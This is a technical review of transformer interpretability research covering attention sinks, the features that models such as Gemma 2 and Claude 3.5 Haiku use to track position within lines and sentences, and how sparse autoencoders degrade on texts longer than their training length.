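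| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Give the first token the position vector for index 1 | 1.7% |
| Swap the processed position signals of the first two tokens | 3.5% |
| Make the same swap with the raw position vectors | 55.7% |
| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 56.1% |
| Remove all position vectors | 9.9% |
| Skip the feed-forward parts | 28.3% |
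| Set the query biases to zero | 25.1% |
| Zero the key weights for the three large entries | 36.7% |
| Zero the key weights for three random entries | 56.3% |

The sink in GPT-2 depends on the position vector and hardly at all on the token. It depends partly on the query bias, but a quarter of the attention still goes to the first position without it. Llama and Qwen models have no position vectors, and RoPE encodes only the distances between tokens, so the first token differs from the rest because it can attend only to itself. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that models without query biases, without feed-forward parts or without any position encoding still develop sinks. A method that removes the sink from one model may therefore have no effect in another.

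Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, looked for signs that appear before a sink does. They counted a sink as formed at the first layer where at least half of the heads give index 0 more than 30% of their attention. Sinks form at different layers for different prompts, so Yang and Song could compare prompts at the same layer of the same model. They measured how the variation among the tokens' vectors is spread over different directions. Adding this measure to a predictor based on current attention raised its average precision from 0.857 to 0.913 for sinks one layer away. In their strictest comparison, the signal was clearest two to three layers before the sink. The signal was weaker on new prompts. For 372 of these in Qwen3, the gain at exactly two layers ahead was positive, but the confidence interval included zero.

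They also altered this spread directly, after a layer had computed its attention, and compared the result with that of random changes of the same size. Later sinks became slightly weaker in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 and stronger in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. So the geometry of the vectors affects sinks, but the direction of the effect varies by model.

### Why models learn sinks

One explanation for attention sinks is that softmax makes attention weights add up to one, so a head must attend to something even when it has no relevant information to retrieve. If so, sinks should disappear once heads have another way to output nothing. Qiu and colleagues provided one by multiplying each head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the current token. Attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average peak activation fell from 1,053 to 94.

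Their variants strengthen the case. A gate restricted to values between 0.5 and 1, which can weaken a head but can't switch it off, left first-token attention at 45.1%. A gate that ignored the input left it at 36.4%. Similarly, Sun and colleagues found that gates in their own models removed the sinks when they depended on the token's current vector, but not when they depended only on its position or embedding. The exception is Rizwan and colleagues' finding that gating did not have its published effect in models of about one million parameters. Models that small may not develop the specialised heads that need a way to switch off.

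Barbero and colleagues give another reason for the sink, which is that it slows over-mixing. Each round of attention adds an average of other tokens' values to a token's vector, and after many rounds the vectors may become too similar to be useful. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the effect spread much further across the other tokens if they left out the BOS token. This is weak evidence on its own, because removing a token that the model relies on also disturbs the model in other ways.

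In a cleaner experiment, they trained models with about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Models trained on 128-token texts had essentially no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many, with similar validation losses. The over-mixing account predicts this because a longer text has more tokens to mix, and the softmax account predicts it because a head has more irrelevant tokens to avoid, so the result doesn't favor either one. The two accounts are also compatible, because a head that can't switch itself off is a problem partly due to the mixing it causes. Gated models show that the sink itself isn't necessary. Qiu and colleagues' gated model predicted text slightly better than the original, with a perplexity of 5.76 against 6.03.

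*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) notes that a sink can limit mixing between tokens even when it contributes to the output. A head that puts all its attention on the sink adds almost nothing only if the sink's value is near zero. If the value is larger and every token receives the same vector, the differences between tokens remain intact.

A third explanation is the causal mask. Lee notes that every later token can attend to the first, while the first receives no information from the others through attention. The first token is therefore always available and always the same, which makes it a convenient sink. This explains where sinks form better than why they exist. The models that Barbero and colleagues trained on 128-token texts had a causal mask and almost no sinks. Rizwan and colleagues removed almost all of the sink from one of their small models by changing only the training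 objective. Diffusion language models, which fill in a text in several passes instead of writing from left to right, also have sinks. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), these sinks move around and often fall on blank spaces or the mask tokens that stand for missing words.

Shi and colleagues trace attention sinks to the collapse of the first token's representation, in which massive activations give it nearly the same direction in every prompt. Its key is then nearly constant too, so heads can match it regardless of the text. The researchers reduced this effect by masking, before attention, some of the entries that had large scaling factors. This weakened the sinks, and a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B improved by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points on five benchmarks.

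Other experiments show that models can form sinks without massive activations. Sun and colleagues added a second rescaling step after each part of a layer, which cut the peak activation from 3,818 to 520 but barely changed the proportion of sink heads, from 46.0% to 44.7%. Replacing the rescaling with a function that treats each entry separately reduced the peak to 153 and raised the proportion to 61%. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, gating the value vectors reduced the peak to 125 but left first-token attention at 29.7%. The sink can also form before the extreme activation. Yang and Song examined 50 prompts in Qwen3, and the extreme activation came at layer 6 in all of them, but the sink formed at layer 3 in ten prompts and at layer 7 in the other forty.

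The most plausible explanation for attention sinks is that heads need a way to do nothing, which softmax doesn't provide. The causal mask makes the first token the easiest one to use as a sink, and many current models do this through massive activations.

### Does it take softmax attention?

Mamba is a useful test because it has no softmax attention. It reads text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size state. One can write its output for each token as a combination of that token and the earlier ones, much as in attention, but the coefficients are matrices, which may be negative and need not sum to one.

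*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for almost all starting points, the vectors of later tokens converge exponentially with depth to the first token's vector or its opposite. The basic proof assumes the same parameters at every depth and one step-size rule for all channels, but another theorem lets the parameters vary with depth. In the trained model Falcon-Mamba-7B, concentration on the first token increased with depth and dominated in the later layers.

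The first token can therefore have an outsized influence without softmax. It is less clear whether this is the same phenomenon as an attention sink. A sink in a transformer receives attention and passes on very little, which helps to keep the other tokens distinct. In the Mamba proof, the other tokens come to resemble the first one, which is close to the collapse that Barbero and colleagues think sinks prevent. The Mamba result supports the idea that reading from left to right favours the first token, but it does little to explain why transformer heads need somewhere to put unused attention.

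### Removing the first tokens, or the need for them

While a model generates text, it caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid computing them again. One way to save memory on long texts is to keep only the most recent tokens in the cache. Xiao and colleagues, who named the attention sink, found that this works until the first few tokens drop out. Perplexity then rises by orders of magnitude, as Rizwan and colleagues recount. Keeping just four initial tokens in the cache returns perplexity to its earlier level.

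Removing the sink does so much damage because heads use it to limit the size of their output. Suppose a head puts 90% of its attention on the sink. If the sink disappears, the weights on the remaining tokens must add up to one, so each becomes ten times larger, and so does the head's output. This happens in a large proportion of heads at once. The oldest token left in the cache can't easily take over as the sink, because its stored key and value were computed when it had earlier tokens to attend to.

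A different test is to omit the usual first token, BOS, so that another token comes first. Barbero and colleagues found that the outcome depends on training. A model trained without a BOS token formed its sink at whatever token came first, and had a loss of 2.70. A model that had always seen a BOS token at the start had a loss of 2.69 with it and 7.56 without it, a rise in perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. Without the BOS token, its sink also vanished. Anyone who collects activations from such a model should therefore check that the software adds the BOS token, because otherwise the measurements come from a model that predicts text very poorly.

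Some newer designs try to make the sink unnecessary. GPT-OSS gives each head a learned sink logit, an extra number z in the softmax sum that belongs to no token:

weight(t,s) = e^a(t,s) / (e^z + sum of e^a(t,u) over all u ≤ t)

The learned logit lets the weights on real tokens add up to less than one, but it only partly replaces the first-token sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a trial in which the logit absorbed much of the attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others. The developers left the logit out of their final design. Yang and Song also found first-token sinks in GPT-OSS.

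Gating removes more of the sink and appears to help with long texts. Qiu and colleagues extended a gated and an ungated model from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens by adjusting their rotary encodings without further training. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on RULER, a test of long-context abilities, and the ungated model scored 31.7. Before the extension, their scores at 32,000 tokens were almost equal, so the sink did little harm within the trained range. Qiu and colleagues suggest that sinks adapt poorly when the rotations change.

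Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses gates in its 24 global attention layers and a form of attention without softmax in its other 69 layers. Rizwan and colleagues note that Moonshot published benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks, so it is unclear how far this design removes them at the model's full context length of one million tokens.

### What the sink does to averages and dictionaries

In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, the first token's vector is more than ten times as long as those at other positions. This one vector can distort an average over the prompt's tokens. For example, if the first vector has length 10 and the others have length 1, the first token contributes a vector of length 1 to the mean in a 10-token prompt and one of length 0.5 in a 20-token prompt.

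Suppose a researcher looks for a "harmfulness" direction by subtracting the mean activation of harmless prompts from that of harmful ones. If the harmful prompts are 10 tokens long and the harmless ones 20, the result contains a component of magnitude 0.5 that reflects only the difference in prompt length. A probe that averages activations across tokens has the same weakness. The first token affects squared quantities even more. In a text of 64 tokens, the first token in this example accounts for 61% of the total squared magnitude, so a method that looks for the directions of greatest variation will mostly find the sink.

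Researchers therefore often exclude the first position. When a model always starts with the same BOS token, the causal mask makes that token's vectors identical for every prompt, so excluding them loses no information about how prompts differ. In a model like Qwen3-4B, the first token may be a word of the prompt, and excluding it discards some content.

Excluding the first token is riskier when the aim is to explain how the model works, because the sink controls how strongly many heads act. Attention maps, however, overstate the sink's contribution, since they show most of the attention going to a token that contributes very little. It helps to multiply each attention weight by the length of the corresponding value vector before interpreting the map.

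Researchers at OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and measured how well the SAEs reconstructed activations at each position. The first position was by far the easiest to reconstruct as measured by normalised error, which divides the squared error by the size of the original. Yet when the researchers replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's predictions worsened considerably more at the first position than elsewhere. This mismatch largely disappeared in the earliest layers and the last, where the first token's activation is closer to normal length.

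Both results can be true because most of the first token's length comes from one nearly constant component. An SAE can reproduce that component with very few latents, which gives it a low normalised error even if it gets the rest of the vector badly wrong. Suppose the component has length 2,000 and the token's content has length 100. If the SAE reproduces the component perfectly but makes an error of length 80 in the content, the normalised error is 80² / (2,000² + 100²), or about 0.16%. For an ordinary token with content of the same length and an error of only 30, the normalised error is 9%, more than fifty times higher. But the last layers cancel the large component, so the model has to predict the next word from a content vector of length 100 with an error of 80. The OpenAI researchers favour an explanation of this kind, in which the large component is useful for later tokens rather than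 for the prediction at the first one.

An error in reconstructing the first token can also affect later tokens, because so many heads depend on the first token's key. In a head where 1,000 other tokens all have a logit of zero, a sink with a logit of 9.1 gets 90% of the attention. If a slightly wrong reconstruction lowers that logit by 0.7, the attention on the other tokens rises from 10% to 18%, and the head's output nearly doubles. This may happen in many heads at once, and the errors carry over into every later layer.

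Training choices affect how much an SAE learns about the sink. With a plain squared error on raw activations, the first token would count far more than any other. The OpenAI team reduced its weight by training on rescaled activations. Their SAEs still learned a latent for the first position, which typically had a value between 14.6 and 14.8 on the first token. The same latent was active on about 30% of all tokens, mostly at much lower values that the researchers could not make sense of and suspected were interference. The label "first token" therefore describes only the latent's strong activations well.

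### Sinks at later tokens

Full stops and line breaks can become sinks too. Sun and colleagues found that these tokens come out of the early rescaling steps unusually large because their embeddings line up with the learned scaling factors. In several early heads, they then attend mostly to themselves whatever comes before them, so they are processed much like a first token. The same feed-forward part gives them massive activations, and their rescaled vectors become almost identical to the first token's.

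These tokens should therefore have a similar effect on averages and on normalised error. They may be harder to deal with, because their positions vary from text to text and dropping index 0 doesn't remove them. A full stop can also carry information about the sentence before it, which a BOS token cannot, so excluding it may lose more. The OpenAI measurements group tokens by position and don't separate these out, so the size of the reconstruction problem for them is unknown.

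Filtering tokens by the length of their vectors is safer than filtering by index. One can plot the length of every token's vector at the relevant layer, set aside those many times longer than the median, and check whether a result changes without them. This would also catch sinks that appear when someone splits a long document, since each piece has its own first token. It would miss sinks without massive activations, such as those in Sun and colleagues' modified models, which show up only in the attention weights.

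## Features that track place in a sentence, paragraph or line

Attention sinks and most positional neurons depend on a token's position in the whole input. Some predictions depend instead on its position within a smaller unit, such as a sentence or line. A full stop becomes more likely as a sentence gets longer, and in an email with lines of at most 72 characters, a line break is due when the line is nearly full. To predict these, a model needs the distance from the last full stop or line break. Two studies found features that track these distances, one in Google's Gemma 2 and the other in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

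### Position latents in Gemma 2

SAE training favours latents that fire rarely, yet some fire on a large share of tokens, and researchers were unsure whether these dense latents were artefacts of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, examined latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens in SAEs for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They removed the dense latents' directions from the activations at layer 25 and trained a new SAE on the result. It learned far fewer dense latents than an SAE trained after ordinary latents' directions were removed instead. The dense latents therefore reflect something in the residual stream.

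Position is a plausible candidate for what dense latents track, since it is relevant to the prediction at every token. Sun and colleagues ran the model on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. For every dense latent, they projected the residual stream onto the latent's direction and compared the result with three distances: from the last full stop, from the last newline and from the start of the input. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the projection always rises with the distance, at whatever rate, and −1 if it always falls. They counted a latent as a position latent if the correlation was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

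| Distance that the latent follows | Where such latents occur | Example from layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| From the last full stop (sentence-tracking) | Mostly before layer 10 | Latent 4341 lights up at the beginnings of sentences |
| From the last newline (paragraph-tracking) | Mostly before layer 10 | Latent 8680 lights up at the beginnings of paragraphs |
| From the start of the input (context-tracking) | Throughout the model | Latent 697 follows the position in the whole text |

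The context-tracking latents resemble the positional neurons in GPT-2. The other two kinds were new.

The latents that passed differ clearly from the rest, but a correlation of 0.4 is modest. It means that the ranks of the distance account for only 16% of the variance in the ranks of the projection. Other factors account for the rest, and latent 4341, for example, is also stronger on topic sentences. The sentence and paragraph groups also overlap. Paragraphs usually end with a full stop, so a latent that correlates with one distance tends to correlate with the other.

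When the researchers added newlines that only changed the formatting, the paragraph latent 8680 did not restart at each one. It seems to track the distance from the last real paragraph break, which the model has to recognise from the text, and the distance from the last newline only approximates this. Anyone who tests such a latent on code or chat logs, where newlines have other uses, could easily measure the wrong distance.

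The evidence for these latents is correlational, because Sun and colleagues did not change the position directions to see whether the model's predictions changed. Their search also favours latents that rise or fall steadily. A latent that is strongest in the middle of a sentence could have a rank correlation near zero, and the search would miss it. The study of Claude found features with this shape.

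### How Claude counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. In the main example, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". This uses 42 characters and leaves eight. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so the model should predict a newline. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits.

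A person looking at the page can easily see whether the next word will fit on the line, but the model receives only tokens, and its input doesn't specify that "called" has six letters. The model has to learn the length of each token, add up the lengths since the last newline, infer the line width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

The researchers first traced which features influenced the prediction on this one prompt. The features came from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for several layers. Two features active on "called" seemed to fire when the line was 35–55 and 45–65 characters long, respectively. To find others, the researchers removed the newlines from a collection of prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They averaged each feature's activation at every character count.

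Ten features each rose and fell smoothly as the character count in a line increased. Their ranges overlap, so about two are active at most counts, and the ranges are wider at higher counts. The model therefore distinguishes 10 characters from 15 better than 110 from 115. This pattern was hard to see from example passages, in which dozens of features looked vaguely related to newlines.

The character count comes mainly from attention heads in the first two layers, which use the last newline as a local attention sink. One head attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The line must be short if the head still attends to the newline, and probably has about 40 characters or more if it doesn't. The head adjusts this second estimate for the length of the recent tokens. Other heads switch at different distances. Five heads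 in the first layer together predict the count with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.93, and eleven heads across the two layers reach 0.97.

### How overlapping features encode one number

In an invented example, features A, B and C peak at 35, 45 and 55 characters, and each falls steadily to zero ten characters from its peak. B therefore fires between 35 and 55 characters, and C between 45 and 65.

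| Characters in the line | A | B | C | Average of the peaks, weighted by activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 38 |
| 42 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 42 |
| 45 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 45 |
| 48 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 48 |
| 52 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 52 |

At 42 characters, for instance, the weighted average is 0.3 × 35 + 0.7 × 45 = 42. Three features are enough to give every value from 35 to 55, including fractions.

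The label "fires at 35 to 55 characters" is true of B, but B has the same activation at 42 characters as at 48. In a 50-character line, "tin" fits after 42 characters but not after 48. Whether A or C is also active distinguishes the two positions. The model represents the number of characters, and B is one of several features it uses to do so.

A label can also hide differences between features. Three features in the dictionary could share a label because they all fire at roughly 20 to 45 characters, but one fires at every line width, one responds more to wide lines, and one responds more to lines that are nearly full. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), which repeats parts of the Claude study on open models, reports that automatic descriptions of such features often miss their role in counting. It ranks features by how much their average activation varies with the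 count, so it also finds those that peak mid-line. One in Llama 3.1 8B peaks near 62 characters, and one in Gemma 2 9B peaks near 69.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that features split up other quantities in a similar way in Llama 3.1 8B. When the quantity was a calendar year, most of their SAEs learned some features for the last digit, which fire every ten years, and others for the decade. They argue that the features represent the quantity only as a group, and that this explains why steering with single features often fails. For example, suppose the invented features A, B and C represent a count of 42, and someone sets C to 1 to make the model act as if the line were at 55. A and B keep their values, so the weighted average is 48.5, and the three activations sum to 2, although no real count gives a sum above 1. To move the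 count to 55, one has to lower A and B as well.

How tidy a group of features is may depend on the quantity it tracks. Gurnee and colleagues found that count features covered nearly the same ranges in dictionaries of three sizes, while Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs usually spread a quantity over more features than it needs. One possible reason for the consistent ranges is that the count starts at zero on every line, which gives the features a fixed reference point.

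### The curve and the comparison with the line width

The count can be described geometrically as well as by the ten features. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 residual stream at each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among these 150 vectors, which lie along a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three dimensions. The ten features sit at points along the curve, and mixtures of neighbouring features approximate the stretches between those points.

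A curve can store the count better than a straight line because it can separate the vectors for different counts while keeping their lengths similar. On a straight line, the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1 to keep neighbouring counts a fixed distance apart, and the rescaling step before each part of a layer would undo much of that difference in length.

It also lets attention compare two counts. Newline tokens have their own features for the length of the line they end, and these trace a similar curve. Several heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, rotate one curve relative to the other. A circle shows the principle. If each character turns the vector by 2 degrees, a count i and a width k are 2(k − i) degrees apart. A head that rotates the count by a further 16 degrees gives the score

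cos(2° × (k − i − 8))

which is highest when eight characters remain, whether the line is 50 or 150 characters wide. With 30 characters remaining, it is 0.72. The real curve has more dimensions, which makes the peak sharper. If the count and the width were single numbers, the score would be their product. A line with 42 characters would score 2,100 at a width of 50 and 6,300 at a width of 150, although the wider line has far more room left.

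The weights of a boundary head show this shift. Before the head's query and key matrices are applied, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards it is close to 1, peaking where the width is slightly larger than the count. One head can't distinguish every distance, because its output can be similar at two of them. The first boundary head, for example, responds almost equally with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. Other heads have different offsets, and the sum of their outputs separates all the distances that matter.

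In later layers, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen place that needs a newline scores higher than a randomly chosen place that doesn't 91% of the time. Some errors occur because the model predicts the wrong next word.

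Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct appears to use the same design for other tasks. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found three heads in layer 18 that compare a current count with a target length and respond near the ends of fixed-length sentences, DNA strings and table cells. In one experiment, the model read two random strings of 30 to 50 characters, followed by a third. The researchers replaced the activations at the closing delimiters of the first two strings with activations from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. It had stored the length at the delimiter, much as Claude stores a line's width at the newline.

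### Does the model use the count?

Gurnee and colleagues tested the curve in two ways. First, they set the main count directions to zero in one early layer. Prediction became much worse where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere, while removing random directions had little effect. Second, in the "aluminum" prompt, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count. Making this edit in three early layers, at the last two tokens, changed whether the model predicted a newline, even when they edited only the six dimensions of the curve. Both tests gave similar results for the directions that track characters remaining.

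The researchers also used their account to construct an input that causes the model to make a mistake. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@" as well as to newlines, because it can mark where to start counting in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line length disrupted the newline prediction, which previously had a probability of 0.79. The researchers tried 180 two-character strings, and a newline was still the top prediction after most of them. The most disruptive strings were mainly code symbols and delimiters. So the count restarts at whatever these heads treat as a landmark, which is usually a newline.

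Todd, Haklay and colleagues found similar evidence in Llama 3.1 8B (*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, 2026). Removing the three main count directions at layer 5 raised the average error in placing a newline from 7.6 to 22.5 characters at a line width of 150. But removing three directions they had fitted to read out the count had little effect at widths up to 150. So the model doesn't always depend on a direction from which researchers can read the count accurately.

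Some models barely track their place in a line. T-Tech found that GPT-2 models put a newline in the right place 12% to 20% of the time, compared with 64% for Pythia-410m, which is smaller than the largest GPT-2. The difference probably comes from how much line-wrapped text was in each model's training data.

### Longer lines and longer texts

A count that restarts at each line should carry over to longer inputs better than one that runs from the start of the input. In a document of 100,000 tokens, line lengths can stay within the tested range, but about 99% of the tokens are further from the start than any token in the search for Gemma's position latents. The heads that count characters in Claude use the last newline and a few recent tokens, which stay just as close when text is added at the beginning. A latent that tracks distance from the start has to represent distances it may never have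 been tested on, and it could flatten out or change direction there.

Neither study tests this. Sun and colleagues looked for position latents only in texts of 1,024 tokens. The Claude study varies the line width and reports accuracy by the number of preceding lines, but doesn't compare the same features early and late in a long document.

The closest evidence comes from Todd and colleagues, who lengthened the lines rather than the documents. A helix fitted to their Llama model explained 69% of the variance in the count directions for counts of 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts of 20 to 300. The helix completes one turn in about 155 characters, and the activations do not make a second turn in those three dimensions. T-Tech found almost the same period in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models using 150-character lines, so the period may reflect the lines that researchers sampled as much as the models.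 A count that restarts at each landmark is therefore safe only while the distances between landmarks stay within the tested range. Minified code, which can put an entire program on one line, would far exceed that range.

Todd and colleagues also found that errors shrink as the number of preceding lines increases. This suggests that the count persists further into a text, but the extra lines also give the model more evidence of the width, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

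Long documents may also mix line widths, a case that Gurnee and colleagues list among those they did not study. Suppose a boundary head ignored how far back a newline was when matching counts to widths. If 80-character lines followed 40-character lines, the head would match the earlier newlines at about 35 characters and signal the end of the line far too early. A useful test would place the same wrapped passage after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens of other text, once with matching line widths and once without, and plot the ten features against the character count each time.

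## Feature dictionaries trained on short texts

An SAE learns only from the positions that occur in its training texts. If those texts have 128 tokens, it never receives an activation from position 500, but a researcher can still run it on a much longer document. An early set of SAEs for GPT-2 small failed badly when people did this.

### GPT-2 small past 128 tokens

Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, released 12 SAEs with 24,576 latents each, one for the residual stream at the input of each layer. He trained them on 300 million tokens of web text, split into pieces of 128 tokens. To check their quality, he replaced the model's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions and measured the next-token loss. The loss rose from about 3.3 to at most 3.6.

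Another researcher evaluated Bloom's SAEs and got far worse losses than Bloom had. The two compared datasets, padding and code before a third researcher, Logan Riggs, found the cause. Bloom had trained and tested the SAEs on 128-token texts, while the other evaluation used longer ones. Their results agreed once both used 128 tokens, so Bloom's figures were correct, but only for texts of that length.

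A follow-up study ran the SAEs on texts of 1,024 tokens. The reconstruction error, the number of active latents and the added prediction loss were normal up to position 128, then rose steeply. The problem was worst in early layers. The layer-0 SAE failed as soon as texts exceeded the training length, while the SAE for the last layer worked up to about position 200. Larger activations were not the cause, because the activation vectors were slightly shorter at later positions.

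The same study used two language tests, and the layers ranked in opposite orders on them. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a short passage. GPT-2 small got 26.6% of 1,000 passages right, and inserting an SAE's reconstructions lowered this only a little at early layers but considerably at late ones. In the Children's Book Test, the model reads 20 sentences of a story and predicts a noun missing from the next sentence. GPT-2 small got 41.9% right without reconstructions. With them, its accuracy fell to about zero at an early layer and stayed at about two thirds of the original at late layers, so a layer chosen by its LAMBADA score would have been one of the worst for reading stories.

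### What breaks at layer 0

The cause is easiest to look for at layer 0, where the activation is just the token's embedding plus its position vector. Two researchers could therefore generate every possible input by adding each token embedding in the vocabulary to each of the 1,024 position vectors, and see which latents fired.

If the SAE has separated the two ingredients, a latent's activation has the form

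f(token, position) = g(token) + h(position)

with either g or h equal to zero everywhere. This turned out to be almost exactly true for positions below 128. To find the latents that encode position, the researchers averaged each latent's activation over all tokens at each position and took the highest of these averages. Only about 50 of the 24,576 latents scored well. The first few positions each have at least one latent to themselves. Later positions share, with one latent covering a range, because neighbouring position vectors are very similar and the sparsity penalty discourages separate latents for similar vectors.

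Beyond position 128, the position latents fire in the wrong places. An SAE sets negative values to zero, and before it does so, the value of a position latent follows something close to a sine wave along the text. Within 128 tokens the wave rises above zero only once. Training puts no constraint on what it does afterwards. Take a latent whose value at position t is

cos(2π(t − 60)/200) − 0.8

The activation of the feature for position 60 is positive from about position 40 to 80 and again from about 240 to 280. So at position 260, the SAE would add the vector for position 60 to its reconstruction.

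Latents for words also misfire. One that should fire on arrows such as "->" also fired on the word fragment "leep" late in a text. A latent fires when the dot product of its reading direction w with the activation exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts w so that none of the first 128 position vectors pushes an unrelated token over the threshold, but it never uses the other 896. For example, if "leep" contributes 1 to the dot product and the threshold is 3, the latent fires on "leep" at any position whose vector contributes more than 2.

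The dictionary is so large that if a small fraction of its latents fire by mistake, they can overwhelm the correct ones. The layer-0 SAE normally has about 12 active latents per token, and if 1% of the dictionary fired by mistake, that would add 246 more. At late positions, the reconstruction was worse than a random vector of similar length.

The researchers suggest that a little extra training on longer texts might fix this. They also doubt the problem matters much for current models, which don't use learned position vectors.

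### How much of the failure is due to position

The evidence that other models avoid the problem comes mostly from the Pythia models, which use RoPE. The researcher who could not reproduce Bloom's figures ran the same check on one of his own SAEs for Pythia-70m and saw no jump at 128 tokens, as one would expect if position vectors caused the problem. However, he had also trained on texts of varying length, up to 128 tokens, and padded the shorter ones at the front. He listed both differences as possible explanations. His check covered only one layer of a very small model.

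It is also unclear how far position vectors explain the failures in GPT-2's later layers. The researchers who ran the 1,024-token tests accepted this explanation for layer 0 but doubted it for later layers. Activations after layer 0 are about ten times larger, so the original position vector is only a small part of what the later SAEs reconstruct. Another possible explanation is that an SAE has to distinguish thousands of overlapping directions, and any unfamiliar input interferes with this, whether or not the unfamiliar part encodes position.

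The size argument may underestimate position, though. GPT-2's positional neurons write more position information into the residual stream, so later layers contain more of it than the original position vector did. One proposed test is to subtract the position vector from the activation before giving it to the SAE, then add the vector back to the reconstruction. This would be conclusive at layer 0, but in later layers the model has already mixed position with content, so there is no single vector to remove.

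### Error along the text in Gemma 2

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test on a model that uses RoPE. They trained more than 400 SAEs on Gemma 2 models and measured reconstruction error at each position in 2,048 texts of 1,024 tokens, excluding special tokens such as BOS. In the middle layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, the error is close to zero at the start of the text and rises rapidly over the first few tokens. How it changes after that depends on which activations the SAE reconstructs.

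| Activations | Reconstruction error after the first few tokens |
|---|---|
| Attention output | Keeps rising, but is almost flat after 100 tokens |
| Feed-forward output | Peaks around the tenth token, then declines slightly |
| Residual stream | Keeps rising and levels off more gradually |

Other layers and dictionary sizes gave similar curves. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because attention is most useful when it has a lot of earlier text to draw on, while the feed-forward part of a layer does much local work, such as recognising short phrases, that needs little context.

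None of these curves changes abruptly, as GPT-2's does. Still, an error averaged over short texts will look lower than one averaged over long texts, because the first tokens, which are easier to reconstruct, make up more of the total. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that later positions are harder to reconstruct. The effect on the model's predictions is less certain. The added loss seemed slightly lower for the first few tokens, but the measurements were too noisy to show much else. The curves end at 1,024 tokens, an eighth of Gemma 2's context length, so they don't show whether the residual-stream error keeps rising slowly after that.

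### What accumulates in the residual stream

A token near the start of a text has little context to represent, while one on the tenth page may represent the topic, the speaker and the state of an argument. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measure this accumulation of context in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and argue that SAEs are poorly suited to it.

Their first measurement is the intrinsic dimension of the activations at a given position, which is roughly the number of directions in which they vary. They take the activations at that position from many texts, scale each to length one, and compute

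dimension = 1 / (average of (x · y)² over all pairs of texts)

If the activations are spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, two randomly chosen activations lie along the same direction with probability 1/k. Their squared dot product is 1 if they do and 0 otherwise, so the average is 1/k and the formula gives a dimension of k. In both models, the dimension rose steadily along the text, but it stayed nearly constant when the researchers shuffled the positions within each text.

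Combinations of the previous 500 activations accounted for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation. Some of this is unavoidable because 500 vectors span a large part of the space. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 entries, so 500 random directions would capture about 22% of the variance if it were spread evenly, and more if it is concentrated in fewer directions. The rest reflects real overlap between a token and its context. The similarity between an activation and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier also changed with position.

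The usual SAE objective contains none of this structure. It adds up one term per token,

loss = sum over t of [ error(t) + c × penalty(f(t)) ]

where f(t) is the list of latent activations at token t and c sets the strength of the penalty. Minimising such a sum is equivalent to finding the most probable activations under a prior belief about them, and here the prior is a product with one factor per token:

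P(f(1), …, f(T)) ∝ e^(−c × penalty(f(1))) × … × e^(−c × penalty(f(T)))

The tokens are independent under a product of this form, and because the factors are identical, the expected number of active latents is the same at token 5 as at token 500.

How much this matters depends on the type of SAE. TopK SAEs use exactly K latents on every token, so they can't use more on later tokens. BatchTopK SAEs fix only the average over a batch, and those in Gemma Scope are trained with a penalty for each active latent, so both can use more latents on later tokens if the gain in accuracy is large enough. The prior allows this but doesn't make it more likely at late positions. Bloom informally observed that the number of active latents sometimes increased over a prompt.

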